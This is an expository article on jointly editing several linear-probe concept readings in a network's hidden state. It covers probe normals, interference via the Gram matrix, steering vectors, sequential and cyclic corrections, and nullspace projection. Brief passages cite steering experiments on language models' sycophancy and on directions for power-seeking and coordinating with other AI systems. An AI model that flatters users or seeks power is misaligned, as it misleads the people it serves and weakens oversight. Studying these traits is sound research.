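# Editing several probed concepts at once in a single hidden state

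## Hidden states, concept probes and what a joint edit must achieve

Editing probed concepts is a way to correct a neural network partway through its computation. It changes only the numbers that the network has computed from the input so far, leaving the input and the network's weights as they are. Suppose a doctor uses a classifier that decides whether a chest X-ray shows anything abnormal, and the software also lists the individual findings that those internal numbers point to. The list mistakenly includes edema (fluid in the lung tissue), which the doctor does not see, and omits a fracture, which the doctor does see. It correctly includes pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The doctor wants to correct the two mistakes, keep the effusion as it is, and see what the classifier then outputs.

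*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same situation. The doctor could overrule the verdict directly, but the paper proposes correcting the findings and letting the network recompute the verdict, because the relation between the two may be nonlinear and unknown to the doctor. The tests included MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with 14 yes-or-no labels from radiologists' reports. The network had to predict one of these labels, whether there was any finding at all, and the other 13 served as the concepts.

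### Hidden states and readings

A network computes its answer in layers, and each layer passes a list of d numbers, the hidden state z, to the next. A language model has one hidden state at each layer for every token (a word or part of a word), and d is typically several thousand. A concept probe is a small model trained on the hidden states of a finished network to predict one human-understandable property of the input.

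Most probes are linear. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state, which together form a vector w, and an offset b. Its raw score is

s = w·z + b,

where w·z means: multiply each weight by the matching number in z and add up the products. This score is the reading of the concept. A positive reading means "present", a negative one "absent", and the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns it into a probability. The conversion also runs backwards, s = ln(p/(1 − p)), so asking for a probability of 95% is the same as asking for a reading of about 2.9. Readings are easier to work with than probabilities because they change in proportion to z.

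The states with a reading of exactly zero form a flat surface, the probe's decision boundary. If two states lie on it, the step u from one to the other satisfies w·u = 0, so w is perpendicular to the surface and is called the probe normal. Steps perpendicular to w do not change the reading, wherever they start, and all the freedom in a joint edit comes from this fact.

A toy version of the doctor's case has a hidden state of three numbers, z = (3, 0, −1), and three probes with offsets of zero.

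| Concept | Probe normal w | Reading now | Probability now | Reading wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.95 | −3 |
| Fracture | (0, 1, 1) | −1 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Pleural effusion | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.88 | 2 |

### The smallest edit for one concept

Take a single concept with reading s and wanted reading t, and look for a change δ to the hidden state that closes the gap. Since w·(z + δ) + b must equal t, the condition on δ is

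w·δ = t − s.

Many changes satisfy this. Any δ splits into a part along the probe normal and a part u perpendicular to it, δ = aw + u. The perpendicular part adds nothing to the reading, so the condition fixes a = (t − s)/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. But u does add to the length of the change, because ‖δ‖² = a²‖w‖² + ‖u‖². The smallest change therefore has u = 0, and the edited state is

z′ = z + ((t − s)/‖w‖²) w.

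The edit moves the state along the probe normal by just enough to make up the shortfall in the reading, t − s. This is the step to the nearest state with the wanted reading, and its length is |t − s|/‖w‖. For edema in the toy case, the shortfall is −6 and ‖w‖² is 2, so the edit adds −3 times (1, 1, 0). The new state is (0, −3, −1), which has the required edema reading of −3, but the derivation did not take the other two probes into account.

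*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) derives the same step for language models as the smallest change that brings a reading inside a permitted range. The change is zero if the reading is already inside. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes the step as a strength, (t − s)/‖w‖, times the unit-length probe normal, and also intervenes only when the state does not already meet the target.

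### Reading a concept and writing it

The formula adds a multiple of the probe normal w to the hidden state, so it uses w both to measure the concept and to change it. One vector may not do both well. A steering direction is a vector v added to the hidden state to strengthen a concept. It need not equal the probe normal, and the two are usually obtained in different ways.

Probe normals mostly come from logistic regression. The hidden state is recorded for inputs with and without the concept, and training looks for the w and b that minimise the average of ln(1 + e^(−ys)), where s is the probe's score and y is +1 for examples with the concept and −1 for the others. Each state has thousands of numbers and there may be fewer examples than that, so a flat surface can often separate the two groups perfectly. When it can, no w is best, because the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Gao and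 colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty on ‖w‖² and tuning its strength on held-out examples. They also rescale each number in the hidden state to unit spread before training, and divide the weights by the original spreads afterwards. Editing requires these converted weights because the edit is applied to the original hidden state.

Researchers very often compute a steering direction by subtracting the mean hidden state of examples without the concept from the mean of examples with it. This difference of class means ignores variation within each group, which a good classifier must take into account.

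A two-channel example from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), a paper about brain recordings, shows why that matters. One channel records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the other records the heartbeat alone. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the ideal probe has w = (1, −1). The second channel gets a nonzero weight because it helps cancel the heartbeat, even though it contains none of the signal.

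When the same probe is used to edit the recording, the formula above raises the reading by 2 by adding (1, −1). This strengthens the signal by 2 but also weakens the heartbeat by 1, which was not intended. Adding (2, 0) is a longer edit (length 2 against 1.41), but it raises the reading by the same amount and leaves the heartbeat unchanged. Haufe and colleagues call the vector that extracts a signal a filter and the vector along which the signal appears in the data a pattern. Their formula gives the pattern, up to scale, as the covariance matrix of the data times the filter. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that for yes-or-no labels the pattern is the difference of class means.

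Pahde and colleagues also tested whether the pattern or the classifier's weights lie closer to a concept's true direction in image networks. They planted artificial concepts in the training images, such as a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-cancer dataset, to compare hidden states for the same image with and without the concept. The pattern was closer to the true direction in every convolutional layer of the network they report on and on all three datasets with planted or synthetic concepts, while the classifier's weights were better at telling the examples apart.

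In language models the two vectors can be a long way from each other. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes and finds a median cosine between weights and pattern of 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in another (1 would mean the same direction, 0 perpendicular). One can still reach an exact reading along a steering direction v, provided w·v is not zero, with

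z′ = z + ((t − s)/(w·v)) v.

However, this step is longer than the smallest one by a factor of one over the cosine, so at these medians it is between three and just over four times as long.

The benefit of steering with the difference of class means instead of a probe direction seems to depend on the concept. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested a range of directions between a classifier-like vector and the difference of class means in three language models, keeping the disturbance to unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of class means than the best direction for probing was. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the models' answers only 21–64% as far as the difference of class means did, but for sentiment the two worked about equally well.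 The paper computes its probes with a closed formula instead of training them, so the figures may not hold exactly for logistic regression.

Whichever vectors go into building an edit, the probe normals decide whether it has met its requirements, because they alone determine the readings.

### The joint problem

Back to the doctor, who has several demands on one hidden state. The concepts fall into target concepts, whose readings must reach given values; held concepts, whose readings must stay where they are; and free concepts, whose readings may change. A joint edit is a single change δ such that

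- wᵢ·δ = tᵢ − sᵢ for every target concept i,
- wⱼ·δ = 0 for every held concept j,
- ‖δ‖ is as small as these conditions allow.

In the toy case, the edema reading must change by −6, the fracture reading by +3 and the effusion reading by 0. The reading for a free concept may change by any amount. If there were also a probe for lung opacity, it might be sensible to leave that concept free, since edema makes lungs look opaque and correcting one reading should probably change the other.

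δ should be small because the hidden state also carries a great deal of information for which nobody has trained a probe. Keeping the change small protects that information only crudely, but it is the only safeguard in this formulation. Cheng and Amo Alonso also keep the edited state close to the original, using closeness as a proxy for text quality. Laguna and colleagues look for the closest state at which the probe gives all the wanted concept values, though in practice they relax this to a trade-off. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) solves a similar problem. It sets a target probability for each concept to add or remove and minimises the total of the steering strengths, but it does not require any other concepts to stay fixed.

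### Why an ordinary network has no concept slots

Editing several concepts at once is easy in a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a fixed list of concepts, one unit for each, and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Correcting two of these concepts means overwriting two numbers, and the other eight stay the same because they sit in other units. Replacing just two predicted concepts with the radiologists' values reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. In a similar model for bird species, the units hold raw scores rather than concept values, so Koh and colleagues set a score to the 5th percentile of its range in training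 to mark a concept as absent, or to the 95th to mark it as present.

The design is still used for chest X-rays. The models in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) predict a vector of clinical concepts before they predict a disease. The drawbacks are that the training data need concept labels and the builders must choose the concepts in advance. Most networks in use have no concept layer.

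An ordinary network usually has no single unit that can be overwritten to change one concept. Single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of feature, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and a concept tends to be spread over many neurons. In the toy state, too, each number counts towards two findings: the first towards edema and effusion, the second towards edema and fracture, and the third towards fracture and effusion. Overwriting any one of them to fix a finding therefore disturbs another. Koh and colleagues (2020) wrote that, even with a linear probe that predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the activations so as to alter that concept alone.

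How much an edit meant for one concept changes the readings of the others depends on how far the probe normals overlap. The Gram matrix, a table of the normals' dot products, records this overlap.

A single edit cannot always meet all the requirements. If two probes had the same normal and the doctor wanted one reading to rise and the other to fall, no δ would do both.

Early evidence suggests that an edit can meet the requirements on the probes without changing the network's behaviour as intended. Laguna and colleagues found that concept edits improved the predictions of ordinary networks on synthetic data and animal photographs, but improved them on chest X-rays only after the networks were fine-tuned for the purpose. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that, in two small language models, the features behind a probe's score mostly differ from those that drive the generated text.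 *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers repeatedly, tried seven ways of choosing a direction for the edit, including the probe's weights and the difference of means. In small evaluations, the edits changed the outputs, but not in the intended way.

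## Why correcting one concept changes the readings of others

In the doctor's toy case, the smallest edit for edema moved the hidden state from (3, 0, −1) to (0, −3, −1). This changed the edema reading to −3, as the doctor wanted. But the pleural effusion reading, which had been right, fell from 2 to −1, lowering its probability from 0.88 to 0.27. The fracture reading fell from −1 to −4, when it should have risen to 2.

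A dot product explains both changes. An edit of size a along the first probe normal adds aw₁ to the hidden state, so the second reading changes by

w₂·(aw₁) = a(w₁·w₂).

The smallest edit that changes reading 1 by r adds aw₁ to the hidden state, where w₁ is the normal of the first probe and a = r/‖w₁‖². This edit also changes reading 2 by r(w₁·w₂)/‖w₁‖², which is the interference of the first edit with the second concept. The interference is zero only when the two normals are perpendicular. For a given r, it depends on neither the hidden state nor the offsets of the probes, so one can calculate it before seeing any input. When concept 1 is edema and concept 2 is fracture, w₁·w₂ is 1 and ‖w₁‖² is 2, so half of any change in the edema reading carries over to fracture. The same goes for effusion.

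### The Gram matrix and the plain sum

The dot products between the probes' normals form the Gram matrix G, whose entry in row i and column j is wᵢ·wⱼ. If an edit adds aⱼwⱼ to the hidden state for each probe j, the readings change by Ga, where a is the vector of amounts aⱼ. The diagonal entries of G give the effect of adding each normal on its own probe's reading, and the off-diagonal entries give the interference with other probes' readings. If all normals have length one, the diagonal entries are 1 and the others are the cosines of the angles between normals.

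*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses a related measure, the squared cosine between two concepts' predictive directions. This shows which concepts are related, but squaring removes the sign, which is needed to predict whether editing one concept will raise or lower the other's reading.

An example with rounder numbers has three unit normals, no offsets and a hidden state of z = 0, so every reading starts at zero. The goal is to move the reading for concept 1 to +1 and the reading for concept 2 to −1, while keeping the reading for concept 3 at 0. The single-concept edits are (1, 0, 0) for concept 1 and (−0.8, −0.6, 0) for concept 2, and the obvious way to combine them is to add them.

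| Concept | Probe normal | Reading wanted | Edit for concept 1 only | Edit for concept 2 only | Both edits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | +1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | −1 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.36 |

Each edit works alone, but together they move each target concept only a fifth of the way, and they move the held concept further than either target. The normals of concepts 1 and 2 have a cosine of 0.8, so raising one reading and lowering the other mostly cancel out. If the goal were +1 for both, the readings would overshoot to 1.8.

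Making the edit stronger does not generally fix the problem. Multiplying the summed edit by five brings the first two readings to their targets of +1 and −1, but it also moves the held reading to −1.8. The first two readings reach their targets only because those targets are equal and opposite. If the target for concept 1 is +2 instead, the unscaled sum puts reading 2 at +0.6, while its target is −1, and a larger multiple moves it further away.

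Both edits in the sum start from the original state. Computing the second edit from the result of the first is a different procedure, and its outcome depends on the order of the edits.

### Edits that do not follow the probe normals

The Gram matrix of the probes describes interference only when the edits are along the probe normals. For edits in any directions, let the rows of a matrix W be the probe normals and the columns of a matrix V be the steering directions. Adding the steering directions to the hidden state in amounts a changes the readings by WVa. The entry of WV in row i and column j is wᵢ·vⱼ, the effect of one unit of steering direction j on reading i, so the off-diagonal entries are the interference. Unlike the Gram matrix, WV need not be symmetric.

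Overlap among the normals, or among the steering directions, therefore doesn't determine whether editing one concept changes another's reading. In the two-channel recording from Haufe and colleagues, the normals are (1, −1) for the signal and (0, 1) for the heartbeat, with a cosine of −0.71. The patterns are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. Yet each normal is perpendicular to the other concept's pattern, so editing either concept along its own pattern leaves the other's reading unchanged.

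Papers on steering usually report how much the steering directions overlap with one another. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) defines its Gram matrix this way. In the paper's terms, an entry of 0.7 means that 70% of a push along one unit-length direction also appears along the other. This equals the change in a probe's reading only if the steering directions are also used as the probes. In the paper's experiments, the steering directions would be poor substitutes for the probes, because the cosine between a value's logistic-regression probe and its steering direction was between 0.01 and 0.09.

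### Where the overlap comes from

Some overlap between concept vectors comes from the network's training data. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained three image networks on artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes. The datasets differed only in how strongly red was associated with triangles. When every combination was equally likely, the concept vectors for red and triangle showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, their cosine similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangle always appeared together, the two vectors were almost as similar as repeated estimates of the same concept. Vectors for mutually exclusive colours often had negative cosine similarity, so a vector for red also meant "not blue" and "not green".

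In the second of these networks, a small step along the red vector also tended to raise the score for the class "striped triangles", because the red vector overlapped with the triangle vector. This made red seem to matter for the class, although red was irrelevant to it. The network probably did not rely on colour, since it classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly.

Better probe data may not help here. If every red training image contained a triangle, adding red squares to the probe data separates the two concepts only if the network's hidden state happens to distinguish them. The experiment does not show how often it does, because the negative examples for the vectors resembled each network's own training images.

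Other overlap comes from the examples used to find the direction. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that an estimate for one concept can absorb the contribution of others that occur with it. For a difference of class means, it is easy to see how much. Suppose each concept, when present, adds its own fixed vector u to the hidden state. If a share p of the examples with concept 1 also have concept 2, and a share q of the examples without it do, then the difference of means for concept 1 is

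u₁ + (p − q)u₂.

In photographs of celebrities, beards and neckties both appear almost only on men. When Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, added the "necktie" vector to the internal code of an image generator, the faces also acquired moustaches and glasses. The researchers then put a white box on 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without one. By the formula, the timestamp direction contains 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 of the box's vector. The timestamp was on 40% of the blond people and 0.5% of the others, so its direction must have contained some hair colour too. That probably explains why subtracting the timestamp direction damaged a classifier for blond hair on images without a timestamp.

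Better probe data can remove only this kind of overlap. If concept 2 is equally common among the examples with and without concept 1, p − q is zero and the unwanted term disappears. The negative examples need to be chosen as carefully as the positive ones. On skin lesions, Nicolson and colleagues got accuracies of only 50–65% for medical concepts with random images as negatives, and 60–75% with images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. Even with balanced data, the probe normals may not be perpendicular. In the two-channel example, the probe for the signal has to subtract the heartbeat even when the heartbeat is completely unrelated to the signal.

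The cosines between concept directions can depend heavily on the estimation method, even with the same network and questions. Pan and colleagues used 1,255 questions about climate to compute directions for four values, such as social justice and factual accuracy, in Llama-3.1-8B. When they used the weights of logistic-regression probes as directions, the cosines between different values were below 0.20. They also ran each question once with a prompt to adopt a persona that stresses the value and once with a neutral prompt, then averaged the differences in activations. These directions and two similar kinds of contrast direction had cosines of 0.70–0.85.

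One likely reason the directions overlap is that all four contrasts include whatever distinguishes a persona prompt from a neutral one. If each direction is the sum of a common part c and an individual part u, and the individual parts are equally long and perpendicular to c and to each other, the cosine between any two directions is ‖c‖²/(‖c‖² + ‖u‖²). A cosine of 0.8 would then mean that the common part accounts for 80% of each direction's squared length. *GEMS* (Deng, 2026) also subtracts one base prompt from several stance prompts, and gets cosines of 0.74–0.87. Comparing the personas with each other instead of with a neutral prompt should remove much of the common part, so the overlap is partly a data problem as well.

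Sadeghi and Becker compute each concept's direction as (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference of class means, Σ is the within-class covariance and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the difference of means, and a small one gives something close to a classifier. Changing λ rotates each direction, so it can change the overlaps between concepts even when the examples stay the same.

Finally, a layer with d numbers can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but networks can represent more features than that, which is known as superposition. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) gives superposition as a main reason why single neurons respond to unrelated inputs. In the simplest case, three concepts in a two-number state, even the best arrangement leaves every pair with a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5, and no probe data can remove this overlap.

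In a large model, having more features than dimensions forces very little overlap between their directions. For n directions in d dimensions, the largest absolute cosine between any two is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))), which is about 0.015 for 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions. An edit's small effects on thousands of unprobed features may still add up, but this crowding doesn't explain cosines of 0.8 between a handful of probed concepts.

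### How large the overlaps are

Two more papers report overlaps between steering directions in language models. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, compared five conversational tones and found that the directions for "concise" and "expert" are partly opposed, while those for "casual" and "empathetic" are partly aligned. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, report a correlation of 0.87 between the directions for seeking power and for coordinating with other AI systems.

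| Source | Directions compared | Model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Logistic-regression probes for four values | Llama-3.1-8B | below 0.20 |
| Pan and colleagues | Contrast directions for the same values | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 to 0.85 |
| Ghasemi and colleagues | Five tones | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.45 to 0.46 |
| Ogasawara and colleagues | Power and coordination | Llama 2 7B | 0.87 |
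| Deng | Empathy, accountability and minimalism | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.74 to 0.87 |

All the high values are for steering directions. The only row for probe normals has low values, but it covers four concepts in one model, which is too little evidence to conclude that probe normals rarely overlap.

Ogasawara and colleagues also show that overlap can affect a model's answers. Before any steering, Llama 2 scored 85.0% for sycophancy and 61.5% for warmth. Steering against sycophancy reduced it to 46.0% but also reduced warmth to 26.5%. Steering for warmth alone raised warmth to 66.0% and left sycophancy at 84.5%. Adding both vectors, which was meant to make the model warmer and less sycophantic, left warmth at 30.0%, about half its original score and close to the 31.0% expected from summing the two separate effects. The researchers attribute part of this drop to a real connection between the traits,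 and whether an edit should break such a connection is a separate question.

High cosines do not always lead to visible side effects. Pan and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-3B towards one value at a time and had another language model compare the answers with unsteered ones. With plain contrast directions, the steered answer stressed the target value more in 55.2% of comparisons and the other values more in 49.4%, where 50% means no change. The other values therefore did not become more prominent, even though they overlapped strongly with the target. With eight values instead of four, however, the other values gained 3.5 percentage points more than the target.

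### Overlap, unequal lengths and growing norms

Adding steering vectors together mostly failed when van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, tried it on Llama 2 7B Chat. They had vectors for myopia (preferring rewards now), wealth seeking, sycophancy, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They summed or averaged them, with or without weights, and added or subtracted the result, which makes eight combinations. Only myopia changed substantially in the intended direction, and opposition to immigration generally moved the wrong way. (The sycophancy vector had almost no effect even on its own.)

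Putting each vector into a different layer worked better. Myopia and wealth seeking then responded about as well as they did to individual steering, though the effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were smaller and less stable. This approach did less well in later tests on Llama-3.2-3B. Pan and colleagues found a gap of 1.5 points between the target value and the others, compared with 5.9 for plain contrast directions.

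Summed vectors can also fail for reasons other than overlap, such as unequal length. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest vector for a personality trait was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest, and that the trait with the longest vector changed from layer to layer. The longest vector dominates a plain sum even if all the vectors are perpendicular. Rescaling the vectors fixes this. An edit with a target reading doesn't need rescaling, because the formula for its size already divides by w·v.

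Another reason is that each added vector uses up some of the disturbance a model can tolerate. Ghasemi and colleagues tested plain addition at the greatest strength that kept the text coherent. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average score for the requested tones, out of 10, rose by 1.95 with one tone, 0.66 with two and 0.27 with three. If three perpendicular vectors of equal length had a sum of fixed length, each would be 58% as long as the sum, so one might expect a gain of about 1.1 with three tones. The measured gain was much smaller, which suggests that overlap between the vectors also reduces it, although the unsteered scores were higher for the larger sets and left less room to improve.

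Deng tries to separate the effect of overlap between vectors from the effect of growth in the hidden state's norm (its length). Adding all three stance vectors at 12 consecutive layers of Qwen3.5-4B made the model useless. The norm rose to 3.4 times its normal value, and the probability of the most likely next word fell from 43% to 11%. To test for interference, Deng measured the cosine between the final hidden state and each vector. It was 0.64–0.66 when that vector was added alone and 0.38–0.43 when all three were added.

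The arithmetic does not support Deng's explanation that overlapping vectors weaken each other enough to cause this drop. Vectors with cosines around 0.8 reinforce each other, so even if each had only a third of its original strength, the push along any one of them would fall by only about 15%, whereas the measured alignment fell by 34–43%. Some of the drop probably comes from general damage to the model.

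Removing parts of the GEMS method one at a time is more informative. The method keeps the norm constant, makes the vectors perpendicular, changes only the attention output, and edits less strongly near the first and last of the chosen layers. Deng scored the model on 50 school mathematics problems.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No steering | 92% |
| Full method | 98% |
| Vectors not made perpendicular | 92% |
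| Applied to the whole layer's output | 4% |
| Plain addition | 4% |

Overlap evidently didn't cause the model's collapse, since the model solved only three fewer problems out of 50 when the overlap was left in. Deng concludes that avoiding collapse requires both keeping the norm constant and editing only the output of the attention step. The experiments directly test only where the edit is made, because no version removes the norm constraint while keeping everything else the same.

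The effect of overlap becomes visible once the norm is controlled. The requested strengths were 0.12 for empathy, 0.08 for accountability and 0.04 for minimalism. Deng measured the resulting change in the hidden state along three perpendicular axes, the first of which is the empathy vector. Shortly after the last edited layer, the changes along these axes were 0.72, 0.41 and 0.30 when the vectors were made perpendicular, and 1.31, 0.29 and 0.27 when the overlap was left in.

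The Gram matrix predicts most of this. In the middle of the edited range, accountability and minimalism have cosines of 0.84 and 0.78 with empathy. The push along empathy should therefore be 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.84 + 0.04 × 0.78 = 0.218, or 1.8 times the requested strength of 0.12, which matches the ratio of 1.31 to 0.72. The amount along the second axis should also shrink to about 0.7 of its value, and it did. The amount along the third axis should have halved, but it fell by only a tenth.

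## Correcting concepts one after another

Adding two single-concept edits goes wrong because each is computed without including the other's effect on its concept's probe reading. To account for this, a sequential edit corrects the concepts one at a time, computing each correction from the state that the previous one produced.

In the doctor's toy case, correcting edema first moves the hidden state to (0, −3, −1), where the fracture reading is −4. Adding three times the fracture normal raises that reading to its target of 2 and gives (0, 0, 2). By luck, this also returns the effusion reading to 2, but it raises the edema reading from −3 to 0, a probability of 50%. Correcting fracture first and edema second ends at (−0.75, −2.25, 0.5). The edema reading is then correct, but the effusion reading is −0.25 and the fracture reading is −1.75, which is further from its target than before the doctor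 changed anything.

### Only the last correction is sure to be exact

Number the concepts in the order of their corrections, and let sₖ be the reading of concept k just before its turn. The k-th step is

zₖ = zₖ₋₁ + ((tₖ − sₖ)/‖wₖ‖²) wₖ.

Correcting concepts one after another repeats the one-concept edit, so each correction is exact when it is made, and the last one stays exact because no other edit follows it. By the interference formula, each later step k changes the reading of an earlier concept i by (tₖ − sₖ)(wᵢ·wₖ)/‖wₖ‖². Several such changes may cancel, as they did for effusion, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

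For two unit normals with cosine c, the damage has a simple formula. Let r₁ and r₂ be the changes that the two readings need at the start. Correcting concept 1 also changes reading 2 by cr₁, so the second correction has to supply r₂ − cr₁. This pushes reading 1 off its target by

c(r₂ − cr₁).

In the numerical example from the previous section, c is 0.8, r₁ is 1 and r₂ is −1, so reading 1 misses its target by 0.8 × (−1.8) = −1.44.

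| Procedure | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Both edits added | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.36 |
| Concept 1, then 2 | −0.44 | −1 | −0.65 |
| Concept 2, then 1 | 1 | 0.44 | −0.36 |
| Concept 1, then 2, then 3 | −0.44 | −0.77 | 0 |

Whichever target concept is corrected first ends up with the wrong sign, which did not happen with the plain sum. Restoring the held concept at the end doesn't help concept 1 and also moves concept 2 off its target.

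A sequential edit does much better when the requested changes agree with the overlap. If both targets were +1, the first correction would also move reading 2 most of the way to its target, so reading 1 would finish at 1.16, compared with 1.8 for the plain sum.

The formula also shows which order to choose when neither concept matters more. If the normals have equal length, the miss is smaller when the concept that needs the larger change is corrected first. In the doctor's case, edema needs a change of −6 and fracture needs one of +3. Correcting edema first leaves edema off by 3, while correcting fracture first leaves fracture off by 3.75.

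### Repeating the cycle

After one pass, the obvious remedy is to go back to the first concept and start again. Stefan Kaczmarz published this procedure in 1937 as a way to solve systems of linear equations. *Survey of a class of iterative row-action methods* (Ferreira, Acebrón and Monteiro, 2024) gives the update in the same form as the one-concept edit. Each equation w·z + b = t describes a flat surface, and each step moves z to the nearest point on one of these surfaces.

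If some state meets all the requirements, the cycle converges to the one nearest the original state, so the total change is the smallest joint edit. Every step adds a multiple of a probe normal, so the total change has no component perpendicular to all the normals. Such a component would lengthen the edit without helping to meet the requirements.

In the example with concepts 1 and 2 only, the state approaches (1, −3, 0). Reading 2 is exact at the end of every cycle, while reading 1 is −0.44, 0.08, 0.41, 0.62 and 0.76 after the first five. Each correction leaves an error lying along one surface, and moving to the other surface keeps only a fraction c of that error, where c is the cosine. A cycle has two corrections, so it multiplies the error in reading 1 by c², which is 0.64 here.

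*Characterizing arbitrarily slow convergence in the method of alternating projections* (2007) gives the general result for two surfaces. After n cycles, the distance to the solution is at most c^(2n−1) times the starting distance, and no smaller bound holds for every starting point. We can use this bound to calculate how many cycles guarantee an error below 1%.

| Cosine between the normals | Cycles needed |
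|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 46 |
| 0.99 | 230 |

Each cycle must also correct the held concepts. With concept 3 included, the example converges to (1, −3, 2.25), but 77% of the error remains after each cycle, so reducing it to 1% takes 18 cycles instead of 11.

With many concepts, the order of corrections within the cycle affects how quickly the state converges. Ferreira and colleagues show that convergence is slow when consecutive equations have nearly parallel normals, because each step barely moves the state. Picking equations at random often helps. In their benchmarks on large solvable systems, the fastest variants either used every equation once before repeating any or spread the choices evenly with quasirandom numbers. With two concepts, random choice only wastes steps, since half the time it picks the concept that is already correct.

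Engineers use the method for problems such as CT scans, where there may be too many equations to store and the software can process each measurement as it arrives. A joint edit with five or ten linear probes involves so few equations that one can compute the limit of the cycle directly.

### When no state meets all the targets

Suppose two probes share the normal (1, 0, 0), but one has a target of +1 and the other has a target of −1. Each correction undoes the previous one, so the shared reading alternates between +1 and −1 forever. *Single Projection Kaczmarz Extended Algorithms* (2015) credits Kunio Tanabe with proving in 1971 that the states converge to a repeating loop whenever no state meets every target. The result then depends on where in the loop the corrections stop.

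Making only a fraction λ of each correction narrows the loop. In the example, the reading ends up alternating between λ/(2 − λ) and its negative, which is about ±0.33 for λ = 0.5 and ±0.05 for λ = 0.1. Censor, Eggermont and Gordon proved the general result in 1983: as λ goes to zero, the loop shrinks to the single state with the smallest sum of squared distances to the surfaces. *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (2018) describes this result. The distance to a surface is the miss in the reading divided by ‖w‖, so this compromise gives less weight to probes with long normals.

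A few probes in a state of several thousand numbers will rarely contradict each other exactly, but near-contradictions seem more likely. If two unit normals have a cosine of 0.99 and the readings must change by +1 and −1, a solution exists, but it is 14 units from the starting state, while either change alone needs an edit of length 1. The cycle takes hundreds of rounds to approach this solution, so someone watching the readings might conclude that the targets are incompatible.

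### Removing concepts in turn

Researchers often want to erase a concept rather than set it to a particular value. The usual method deletes the part of the hidden state along the probe normal, so that w·z becomes zero. This projection equals the one-concept edit with the probe's offset b as the target reading.

Removing two overlapping concepts one after the other can bring the first one back. Take the normals (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the state (0, 1, 0). The state has no component along the first normal, so removing concept 1 changes nothing. Removing concept 2 then gives (−0.48, 0.64, 0), which has a component of −0.48 along the first normal. Projecting out the span of the two normals (all their linear combinations) would instead give (0, 0, 0). Repeatedly alternating the two removals approaches the same point, by a theorem of John von Neumann that *The Method of Alternating Projections*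 (2018) presents.

Iterative nullspace projection, a well-known removal method, avoids this problem because of how it trains its probes. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed one property, such as gender, from word vectors. They trained a linear classifier for it, projected out the classifier's normal, trained a new classifier on the projected data, and so on. Under standard training, each new normal is a combination of the training vectors, which have no component left along the earlier normals, so it is perpendicular to all of them. The projections therefore give the same result in any order, and together they remove the whole span of the normals. To guard against numerical errors, the released method computes the joint projection from all the normals instead of multiplying the separate projections.

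After 35 rounds on a set of common English word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at recognising gender bias in words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, so the method hides gender bias only from linear probes.

The guarantee does not hold for separate probes for edema and fracture that are both trained on the original hidden states. Training the fracture probe after removing edema from the hidden states would make the normals perpendicular, but that probe would detect only the fracture information that remains.

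This may be why order still mattered in a master's thesis, *Study on Iterative Nullspace Projection Debiasing of Multiple Attributes of Word Embeddings*, which removed gender and race from word vectors. Removing them one after the other gave very good or very poor results, depending on the order, while removing both together gave moderate results.

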